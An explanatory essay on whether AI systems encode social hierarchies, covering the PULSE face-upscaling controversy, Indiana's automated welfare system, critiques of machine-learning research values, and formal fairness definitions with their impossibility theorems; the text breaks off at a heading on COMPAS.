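# Whether AI systems encode social hierarchies, and whether technical fairness methods can answer the charge

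## What the dispute is about

Employers, police forces, banks and schools use software trained on past records to help them make decisions about people. Critics charge that this software encodes social hierarchies, meaning lasting rankings of groups (by race, gender, class, caste and so on) in status, resources or power. Many computer scientists reply that unfair treatment can be defined, measured and reduced. Others think the proposed fixes do harm of their own, and would rather have accurate predictions and one rule for everybody. The subject is usually called "algorithmic bias". In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Stinson (2022) traces part of the acrimony to people meaning different things by "algorithm" and by "bias".

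### The blurred photograph

In June 2020 a programmer released an easy-to-run version of PULSE, a Duke University model that turns a tiny, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Another Twitter user tried it on a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The network inside PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun wrote that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." The argument lasted a week. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), LeCun had by then apologised for how he had communicated and left the site.

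LeCun qualified that first tweet in a thread that The Gradient preserved. He said he had meant only this one model, and he listed five causes of societal bias in such systems: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. He still held that data is now the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features from raw input instead of relying on ones engineers design by hand. He proposed showing the network each category of example equally often.

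PULSE searches realistic faces invented by StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company NVIDIA, for one that matches the blurred input when shrunk. It doesn't really sharpen the input itself. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the input alone can't determine which one comes out. After the Obama picture spread, Menon, Damian and colleagues investigated the cause of the problem in their paper *PULSE* (2020). They changed the region of StyleGAN's space that the program searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to matter. They concluded that StyleGAN itself produces white faces much more often than others, and cited an earlier analysis that had counted 72.6% of its faces as white and 10.1% as Black.

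That seems to support LeCun. But the artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge, in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), that he got more non-white faces from the same StyleGAN and the same blurred picture of Obama by changing only how he searched. His result is hard to reconcile with the Duke team's, and a handful of sample pictures is too few to settle which is right.

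A year later, *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) reported a controlled test with pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers trained a generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then shrank 125 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures to eight pixels by eight and had PULSE restore them. It turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of the 500 dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions in training and testing, PULSE got 1 of 500 cats and 123 of 125 dogs wrong, as LeCun's Senegal prediction implied. But PULSE also made the imbalance in the data considerably worse. In the first test, cats made up 20% of the pictures that went in and about 5% of those that came out.

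The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and suppose even the most cat-like blur is at most twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Then the chance that the animal is a dog is at least

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A program that always gives the likeliest answer will therefore say "dog" every single time, even though nothing in its data is false. Jalal and colleagues proposed drawing the answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities. With the same generator and the same pictures, that made 70 mistakes on cats and 59 on dogs. (Equal numbers of mistakes are still far from equal rates: that is 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs. The paper concedes that a minority will always have the higher error rate under this method.)

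So the fault lay in both the data and the rule for choosing an answer. Gebru's objection was broader. She had told researchers that fairness "is about society as well" in a computer-vision conference tutorial, quoted by VentureBeat, that she urged LeCun to watch. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, found it astounding that nobody had tested the model on people of colour before release, and attributed this to who gets to build such systems, an issue that no experiment on cats and dogs addresses.

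### How a predictive model is made

PULSE produces pictures. Most of the dispute concerns models that produce predictions about people, and a hiring example is enough to explain them.

Suppose a company receives ten thousand applications a year and wants software to pick whom to interview. It starts with *training data*, the files of everyone it hired in the past ten years. From each file it extracts *features*, such as degree, years of experience and the words in the CV. The company wants to know who will be good at the job, but its database doesn't record that. So it picks a *target variable*, a recorded outcome that stands in for being good at the job, such as whether the person's manager gave them a top rating after one year. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weight on each feature until its predictions for past employees match their actual ratings as closely as possible on average.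 The resulting model gives each new applicant a *score*, perhaps 0.62, which the company reads as a 62% chance of a top rating. The *decision* is to interview everyone who scores above a *threshold*, which the company sets at 0.6.

People made choices at every step. If the company had picked "stayed three years" as its target, the same applicants would have ranked in a different order. The threshold probably reflects how many interviews the managers have time for.

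Suppose the company worries about sex discrimination. Sex is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination, so the company deletes that column from its data. This usually helps less than one would hope, because other features act as *proxies*, measured quantities that stand in for the missing one. Amazon had this problem with a recruiting tool it later abandoned. According to *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), the tool had learned from ten years of mostly male CVs, and it marked down graduates of women's colleges and any CV containing the word "women's".

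Proxies can look innocent. From US census data, Stinson calculates that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. If a company read applications in alphabetical order and stopped when the interview slots ran out, it would be sorting partly by race. Something close to this happened in 2020, when Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The dataset had no errors to correct, and Stinson points out that changing it would have meant giving people new surnames.

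The remaining term is *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Suppose 40% of the men in the company's files got a top rating, and 25% of the women. A model that fits those files well will tend to score women lower if its features contain any proxy for sex. The files would look the same whether managers rated women harshly, the company put women in posts where top ratings were rare, or the men really did perform better, for reasons that may themselves go back to unequal training. Much of the dispute is over what to do about such gaps, including the long fight over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

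*Biased Programmers?* (2020), a field experiment, gives the data and the programmers as the two leading explanations for why such a system goes wrong, and allows that both probably contribute. Stinson argues that asking which of them is responsible confuses where in the system the bias sits with who, if anyone, is to blame for it. Even well-meaning people can introduce bias when they choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or use it. Her clearest case of trouble outside the data is the British school-leaving grades of 2020. With exams cancelled, officials used a model to adjust teachers' grades in line with each school's past results. The record of those results was complete, but the model could not predict an A* at a school that had never had one, however good the pupil. Our hiring software would be doing the same if it refused a high score to anybody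 from a university whose graduates had never earned one.

### Four claims in one phrase

"AI encodes social hierarchy" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The charge that an AI system encodes social hierarchies can mean that its outputs differ by group. Hiring software, for example, might select 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants for interviews, or make more mistakes about one group than another. Anyone with the records can measure these differences, but measuring them doesn't establish that they are unfair.

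The charge that AI systems encode social hierarchies can mean that their categories come from unequal institutions. "Top rating", for example, is a category that managers made up and apply. Showing that it carries a hierarchy requires finding out who created it, for what purpose, and how they used it. The choice of categories also affects mathematical tests of fairness. Jalal and colleagues prove that if an image restorer can't perfectly tell South Asian from East Asian faces, it can't represent groups equally well both when people are divided into white and Asian and when they are divided into white, South Asian and East Asian. This is because turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one is an error only under the finer grouping. Somebody has to choose the grouping, and that choice determines which systems pass the test.

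A different claim is that using AI shifts power towards those who own it. A company that scores applicants with AI sees every score, while the applicants see nothing and can't dispute the result. Stinson gives the example of surveillance, where police forces can get tools such as Clearview AI's face search and the communities they police generally can't. AI could shift power in this way even if its outputs were perfectly equal across groups.

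Finally, the phrase can refer to the research field's values about what is worth building and what counts as success. Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy, which researchers often treat as the obvious goal, is a choice that favours whoever is in the majority. The PULSE paper provides some evidence for this from its own tests. Menon and colleagues tested their model on CelebA HQ, the accepted benchmark for this kind of work, where almost 90% of the faces are white. PULSE found a matching image every time, and they admit that a field relying on this benchmark may not notice problems of bias.

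These claims are easy to confuse. The Obama picture is decent evidence about outputs and, with the benchmark, some evidence about the habits of a field. It is almost no evidence about power, because the face generator was offered purely as an art project. Conversely, if the hiring company interviewed men and women at identical rates, that would not answer someone who objects that applicants have no say in how it judges them.

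### Two kinds of harm

Nobody lost a job or a loan over the Obama picture, but many people thought it did harm. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave a keynote in 2017 that supplied terms for the difference. An allocative harm, as Gizmodo quoted her, occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Rejecting a qualified job applicant is an example. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, erases it or reinforces its subordination, whether or not anyone loses anything tangible. If the hiring software wrote summaries of candidates that described the women as supportive and the men as leaders, that would be a representational harm even if everybody got an interview. Crawford had developed the distinction in a paper that year with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

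Allocative harm is much easier to measure than representational harm, because it happens at a definite moment and produces numbers, while representational harm works slowly on attitudes and beliefs. According to Packt Hub's notes on the keynote, Crawford also said that representational harm is at the root of allocative harm. The distinction between the two is useful even if one rejects this strong causal claim.

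### The field and its three positions

Worries of this sort are older than machine learning. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces them back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerise Bank of America in the 1950s and came to think that computers let large institutions harden the structures they already had. The usual starting point for the modern field is a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, *Bias in Computer Systems*. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report from the same year (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), summarises the scheme, in which a system is biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes older than the system, like the managers' harsh ratings. Technical bias comes from design problems, such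 as squeezing "good at the job" into a number. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, for example when the company opens an office in a country where people write CVs differently. Interest grew sharply in 2016, when Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published a legal analysis of how data mining can discriminate and ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS. In February 2018 researchers held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now called FAccT) in New York, where Joy Buolamwini and Gebru presented their finding that commercial face-analysis software did worst on darker-skinned women.

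Three positions have formed since. The *social-embeddedness critique* holds that institutions, data practices and power shape AI systems, so no system is neutral and nobody can judge one apart from its setting. *Technical fairness research* defines fairness mathematically, measures it in models, and changes the data, training or outputs to improve it. The third position is that AI systems should predict accurately and treat individuals equally, and that fairness constraints distort both.

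Many researchers hold parts of more than one position. Gebru, the critic in the 2020 exchange, became known partly for measuring error rates. She also helped to devise the "model card", a standard sheet reporting how a model performs on different groups, and the PULSE paper gained one after the controversy began. LeCun included deployment in his own list of causes. Jalal and colleagues, whose paper is mostly theorems, draw their doubts about racial categories from critical race scholarship. They also grant that their method, which represents groups in proportion to their size, conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities should get particular attention.

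## The case that AI systems carry social hierarchy

The social-embeddedness critique has four premises. Anyone who builds an AI system must choose what to record, how to classify it and what to optimise. Institutions with unequal power make those choices. The choices favour some groups over others. The institutions then present the results as objective, which makes them hard to challenge. If all four are true, a system can preserve a social hierarchy even when the code works and nobody involved intends harm. The critics mostly argue from cases, and one of the most detailed involves no machine learning.

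### Welfare by fax

In November 2006 the governor of Indiana, Mitch Daniels, announced a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with a group of technology companies under IBM and Affiliated Computer Services. They would process applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then people had applied in person at a county office. Now they would apply online, fax in their documents and wait for a call-centre worker to interview them by phone. No caseworker followed a family any more, and whoever was free took the next task in a computerised queue. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks described the results in 2015 in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, and Indiana became one of the three cases in her book, Macmillan's *Automating Inequality*. (The others are a ranking of homeless people in Los Angeles and a model in Pittsburgh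 that tries to predict which children will suffer abuse or neglect.)

The companies started with an area that included the city of Muncie. Applicants there waited 20 or 30 minutes on hold, and some used up their mobile minutes before anyone called back. The document centre, 40 miles away, lost so many faxes that advocates called it "the black hole in Marion". One page too dark to read could make an application fail. The system recorded such mistakes as "failure to cooperate". A deaf woman told a public meeting that the call-centre staff didn't understand the relay service she used for phone calls, and had told her to get help.

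Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with cancer. The state cut her off for failure to cooperate. She also lost her food stamps and free transport to the doctor, and could no longer afford her medication or rent. In an interview carried by WCLK (2018), Eubanks said that Young died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

By 2009 Indiana had turned down or cut off more than a million people, and denials were up 54% on the previous three years. Some of that increase may be due to the recession, since more people were presumably applying and the same rejection rate would produce more denials. Muncie's county offers better evidence. The number of households on food stamps there fell by more than 7%, while requests for food assistance across the state rose by 4%. Daniels eventually cancelled the contract and called the plan a "flawed concept".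 IBM blamed unexpected events, but Eubanks replies that Florida and Texas had already tried nearly identical systems, with similar results.

### Who chooses and who loses

The idea that a design can settle a political question owes much to the political theorist Langdon Winner. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parks and highways, made about two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses. In Winner's account, this kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, from getting to the beaches. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a related argument in their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*. They studied classifications ranging from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, and argued that every category makes some things visible and hides others.

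The code "failure to cooperate", for example, covers both an applicant who refuses to hand over a payslip and one whose fax came out too dark. Once a clerk has entered the code, nobody working from the database can tell the two apart. If the state later trained a model on these records to predict who will cooperate, the model would probably give low scores to people who are sick, deaf or short of phone credit, and it would be predicting its target variable correctly.

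Somebody also chose which mistakes the system should avoid. A Medicaid lawyer told Eubanks that it "seems to be set up to play gotcha". She took him to mean that the state would rather deny ten eligible people than pay one ineligible one. By Indiana's own statistics, 5.3% of food-stamp dollars were paid out wrongly in 2005, while about 26% of the people entitled to food stamps weren't getting them. The first figure is a share of dollars and the second a share of people, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they don't clearly show that fraud was the bigger problem. The applicants had no say in which mistakes the system avoided. Daniels was a likely presidential candidate at the time, and his state had cut its welfare rolls by only 6% in ten years, compared with 58% nationally.

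In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford extends the point about power from single agencies to a whole industry. She describes the mines that supply AI's metals, the low-paid workers who label its data, and the people whose photographs and words companies collect without asking. She argues that AI on this scale needs so much capital that it tends to serve those who already have it.

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble reports that when she searched Google for "black girls" in 2011, the first results were pornography. This is her best-known evidence that search engines favour some groups over others. Google sold advertising, pornographers were good at getting their pages to the top, and Black girls had no comparable way to influence the results for their own name. Noble's explanation therefore doesn't depend on any engineer being racist. By the following year pornography no longer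 came first for that search, so Google could evidently have produced different results all along. However, one search term is weak evidence of how search engines treat Black people in general.

Critics often cite a system used to score people in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. Families bore all the harm from its mistakes, while the state recovered money when it was right.

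Abeba Birhane draws a general approach to ethics from cases like these, which she calls relational ethics in *Automating Ambiguity* (2021). It starts from people's relations with one another and from those whom a technology harms most, and it puts understanding people ahead of predicting them. Birhane also denies that bias is a deviation from some correct description of the world. This directly challenges Yann LeCun's suggestion of showing a network each category equally often. If officials have always investigated poor families more than rich ones, the records may describe their work accurately, and a more balanced sample of the same records won't show which rich families cheated.

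Eubanks acknowledges that the older arrangements were unfair. Until the welfare-rights movement of the 1960s, white caseworkers used vague rules about a "suitable home" to keep Black families off the rolls. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin examines what changes when software takes over. She uses the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce old inequities but that people promote and see as more objective than what came before.

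Weinberg's *Rethinking Fairness* (2022) surveys 58 critiques of technical fairness work from 2015 to 2021 and sorts them into nine themes, one of which is the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation. Weinberg cites the historian Rodrigo Ochigame on an earlier case. When US civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers pricing policies by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness", which it presented as complex, technical and apolitical. Debate then shifted from whether insurers should sort people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate. Credit-scoring companies used similar claims of objectivity in the 1970s to stop legislation that would have banned their scores.

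A claim to objectivity can work as a defence, as it did for the insurers, but it doesn't always. In Indiana, five hundred people filled a town hall, the governor admitted failure, and Young won her appeal, though too late to help her.

### A hundred influential papers

All these critics chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, were more systematic. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every property presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, tried the scheme on ten papers, and added new values as they found them. After merging similar values,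 they had 59 values and more than 3,500 annotated sentences.

Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need, and four made a rigorous case that their work served one. Ninety-eight didn't refer to possible harms, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video. One paper mentioned that there might be harms, and one discussed them.

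How far can we trust the coding? Pairs of annotators both read 40% of the papers, and on whether a value was present they agreed 87% of the time. This sounds better than it is. Most values are absent from most sentences, so two people who wrote "absent" nearly every time would agree a great deal without reading anything. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

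where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. It is 0 if the annotators do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree. The team reports 0.45 for values, using a variant of this formula, which counts as moderate. (If the plain formula applied, 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.45 would mean that chance alone gives about 76%.) On the simpler questions of whether a paper discusses social needs and harms, they reached 0.60 and 0.79, and they largely agreed on which values were commonest. So the figures on harms and the top of the ranking are probably sound, and the label on any single sentence is less so. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a generally admiring summary, asked for a broader test of agreement.

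Birhane and colleagues also argue that the popular values concentrate power, but the evidence for this is thinner. Their best example is efficiency. Of the papers that emphasize it, only 15% emphasize needing few resources. In many of the others, the purpose of efficiency is to train larger models on more data, which is most useful to whoever owns the most computers. This is a reasonable reading of those papers, but an algorithm that needs less computation also helps a small laboratory, whatever its inventor intended. And one of the team's randomly chosen examples of efficiency, a sentence about projecting a vector onto a geometric shape called the ℓ1-ball, does not clearly favour anyone.

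The sample also stops in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement of broader impacts, so the figure of 98% can't describe today's papers. It also doesn't describe computer science as a whole. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists ten popular values, based on 100 abstracts from many subfields that three researchers coded. The list includes "Fairness, Bias, Privacy & Ethics" and societal implications. The researchers used it to detect values automatically in far more abstracts. Birhane's team had also tried automatic methods and found that they favour whatever is easy to spot.

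### Company money

The same 100 papers show that the field has moved closer to big technology companies. Of the papers from 2008 and 2009, 13% had an author from one, compared with 47% of those from ten years later. Counting funding as well as authorship, the share of papers with ties to them rose from 21% to 66%.

A larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), gives much lower numbers. It examined the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% by 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as companies did.

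The two studies count different things. A Google employee who writes a paper at work has no reason to thank Google for a grant, so acknowledgements set a lower bound on industry's role. Birhane's team also looked only at the most cited papers, where companies do especially well. Gnewuch and Ruas found the same pattern, with 12% of industry-funded papers reaching their threshold for high citation, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry funding may increase a paper's influence, or companies may pick researchers who would have been highly cited anyway. Citation counts can't distinguish the two. Industry-funded papers were also disproportionately likely to cite one another, but only by about 2% compared with other kinds of funding. The study's data end in 2022, as the ChatGPT boom was starting.

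The worry about industry funding is more about which questions researchers ask, and none of this shows that sponsors decide what researchers conclude. Weinberg wrote her survey of critiques with money from a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon, and part of the survey criticises that programme for taking AI's benefits for granted. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier count, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

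### Is it trivial?

Birhane and her colleagues concede that people rarely argue in print that machine learning is neutral. One could therefore object that "AI is value-laden" is hardly worth arguing at length if it means only that AI, like every other designed object, suits some people better than others. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, for example, the sociologist Joerges (1999) quotes Bruno Latour's claim that automatic door-closers discriminate against the very small, the very old and furniture removers.

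One reply is that people who would never defend neutrality outright still rely on it. They say "garbage in, garbage out", or that a method's social effects are outside their expertise, which shifts responsibility to somebody else. This seems a fair description of a habit, but it doesn't make the general claim more informative.

A better reply is to make the claim specific enough that it could be false. Dotan and Milli (2020) do this in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, which examines the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. They compare two hypothetical kinds of model, one that does better with little data and one that does better with a lot. Which is "better" depends on how much data the test provides. In 2012 a neural network won the annual contest built on ImageNet, a database of over 14 million pictures. On their account, researchers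 then switched to neural networks and began judging all models under the conditions that suit neural networks best, with plenty of data and computing power. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which the computing power used for landmark results doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Judging research this way favours whoever can afford the data and the machines. It also makes privacy harder to protect, since it rewards collecting more data.

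Dotan and Milli's argument concerns one kind of hierarchy, the advantage of rich organisations over poor ones, and by itself establishes nothing about race or sex. It depends on the resources that the winning method happened to need. If that method had needed only five hundred examples and a laptop, the same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion. Neural networks did get better at recognising pictures, so the argument doesn't show that the field chose badly.

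### Bridges and buses

The other objection is that a tool's origin doesn't determine what it does. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of the mathematics of correlation and regression, were eugenicists, but economists now use regression to detect pay discrimination.

Winner's bridges are an awkward example of the same thing. He took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Joerges found that Caro's evidence for the motive was two interviews, with an engineer who had worked for Moses and a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks anyway, so higher bridges wouldn't have let buses through. Ordinary roads and a railway also crossed Long Island. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and thinks he was racist in the way that nearly everyone in his class was.

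Evidence since 1999 has somewhat strengthened the case that Moses meant to keep people out, but weakened the case that his bridges succeeded. The historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. But City Journal describes a bus company's timetable from the summer of 1937 with several daily routes from Flushing to Jones Beach, the most famous of the beaches in question. Jones Beach did stay largely white. In a 1951 report that Joerges quotes, Moses attributed the absence of the poor to the one-way fare of 80 cents, which he said drove low-income families to Coney Island instead.

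Critics can make the same argument without the bridges by using another example from Winner's essay, a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The harvester was so expensive that it only made sense on large farms, and thousands of small growers went out of business. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted against them. The harm was a foreseeable effect of the machine, so critics can cite it without having to guess at a motive.

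They can also point out that a trained model differs from a bridge. Moses's opinions could affect a bridge only through a decision about its height, whereas a model's training data shapes its predictions by design, because training reproduces patterns in the data. This requires no prejudice from anyone, as when PULSE turned cats into dogs. Audits of image datasets have found offensive labels for people, which a model can learn in the same way. For AI, then, an unequal origin is a good reason to expect an unequal effect, but it isn't proof. Designers can correct for a pattern they know about, and the people who use a score can ignore it or use it to send help instead of investigators.

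The claim survives both objections if it is limited to particular systems. Its proponent must identify a choice, the institution that made it and the alternative it rejected, then show that the choice left already disadvantaged people worse off. Indiana's case meets this standard fairly well. The state had a working alternative in its county offices and a warning from Florida and Texas, and the people who lost out were poor and often ill or disabled. Eubanks's article has no figures by race, so the case supports a claim about class and disability but leaves race open. The broader claim that all AI encodes hierarchy either applies equally to doors or needs evidence that nobody has collected.

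The narrower claim is still a problem for anyone who hopes to find unfairness by comparing error rates. Suppose Indiana had wrongly cut off the same share of Black and white applicants. O'Sullivan argues that such equal treatment does nothing for poor families if the policy itself is to target them for fraud investigations. Nearly everyone in the files was poor, so no comparison within the files would have shown that the state was asking far more of people on food stamps than of anyone else.

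## The case for measuring and reducing unfairness formally

Comparing error rates would have missed most of what went wrong in Indiana, and technical fairness researchers can accept that. They ask only that anyone who calls a scoring system unfair name the quantity that should be equal between groups. Anyone with the records can then check whether it is equal, and critics who think it is the wrong quantity can object to a particular equation. But there are many reasonable quantities to choose from. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list 20 measures of fairness, most of which handle only one protected attribute at a time. Five definitions are enough to follow the main dispute.

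### Two groups of a thousand people

Suppose a court uses a model to flag people who are likely to commit another crime. It scores 1,000 people from each of two groups. In Group A, 500 will reoffend, and in Group B, 200 will, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the people who will reoffend (its *true positive rate*), and 70% of the people it flags will reoffend (its *precision*, or positive predictive value). These rates give the following head counts.

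| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will reoffend, and the model flags them | 350 | 140 |
| Harmless | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless, but the model flags them | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone the model flags | 500 | 200 |

In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means that a person reoffends, $\hat Y=1$ that the model flags them, and $G$ is their group.

*Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

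$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b).$$

Our model fails demographic parity, since it flags 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B. (The US four-fifths guideline compares the same two rates as a ratio.) *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples of rules that satisfy demographic parity but are blatantly unfair to individuals. A bank could lend to the most reliable applicants in one group and to unreliable ones in the other, so long as the percentages matched. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that demographic parity would rule out even a perfect model. In our example, a model that made no mistakes would fail because it would flag 500 people in one group and 200 in the other.

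*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, requires equal treatment among people who turn out the same way:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Our model flags 70% of the people who will reoffend in each group, so it passes the test for them. It fails for people who will not reoffend, because it flags 150 of 500 in Group A, a *false positive rate* of 30%, and 60 of 800 in Group B, a rate of 7.5%. A person in Group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in Group B. A weaker version of the test, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people with the better outcome. For example, it could require that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

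*Equal precision*, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,G=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,G=b).$$

Here our model passes, with 350 out of 500 and 140 out of 200. *Calibration* extends the idea from a yes-or-no flag to every value of a score $S$:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=b)=s.$$

If a score of 0.6 meant a 60% risk for one racial group and 40% for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

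*Individual fairness*, from Dwork and colleagues, drops the comparison of groups and requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y).$$

The distance $d(x,y)$ measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the system gives person $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan can differ by at most ten percentage points. A bank could satisfy this condition by giving everybody the same chance, so the method looks for the rule that meets it with the smallest loss to the bank, which a computer can find efficiently.

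Finding $d$ is the hard part. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, with the public free to argue about it, and they admit that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition so that it applies to similar subpopulations instead of every pair of people. It then needs only a small random sample of the distances, which somebody still has to supply. Individual fairness also allows gaps between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that it guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups are already close under $d$. If $d$ counts income and one group is much poorer, the bank may lend to it much less.

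### Why the definitions conflict

Our model's false positive rates of 30% and 7.5% look like the work of a careless programmer, but they follow from the other numbers. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The model correctly flags $TPR\times pN$ of them, where $TPR$ is the true positive rate. If its precision is $PPV$, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong flags for every correct one. Multiply the two to get the number of wrong flags, then divide by the $(1-p)N$ harmless people in the group:

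$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR.$$

For Group A this is $1\times\tfrac{3}{7}\times 0.7=0.30$. For Group B it is $\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{3}{7}\times 0.7=0.075$.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that equal precision ($PPV$) and equalized odds (equal $FPR$ and $TPR$) are incompatible when the base rate $p$ differs between groups. The exception is a model that never flags a harmless person. Its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it can meet both criteria even if it misses 30% of the reoffenders in each.

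Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They ask for calibration within each group. They also ask that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend should too. Call these two averages $y$ and $x$. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so

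$$p=p\,y+(1-p)\,x,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-y)=(1-p)\,x.$$

This gives $1-y=x$ with a base rate of 50% and $1-y=4x$ with a base rate of 20%. Both equations hold only if $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means every harmless person scores 0 and everyone else scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

The only exceptions to this theorem are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Chouldechova's way out doesn't work here, because a model that flags only people who will reoffend leaves 650 people unflagged in Group A, of whom 150 will reoffend, and 860 in Group B, of whom 60 will. Unflagged people would then have a 23% risk of reoffending in Group A and a 7% risk in Group B, which violates calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base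 rates.

The proof applies to human estimates as well as a computer's. A judge who privately estimates each defendant's risk faces the same conflict, but nobody notices because she doesn't write her estimates down.

### COMPAS

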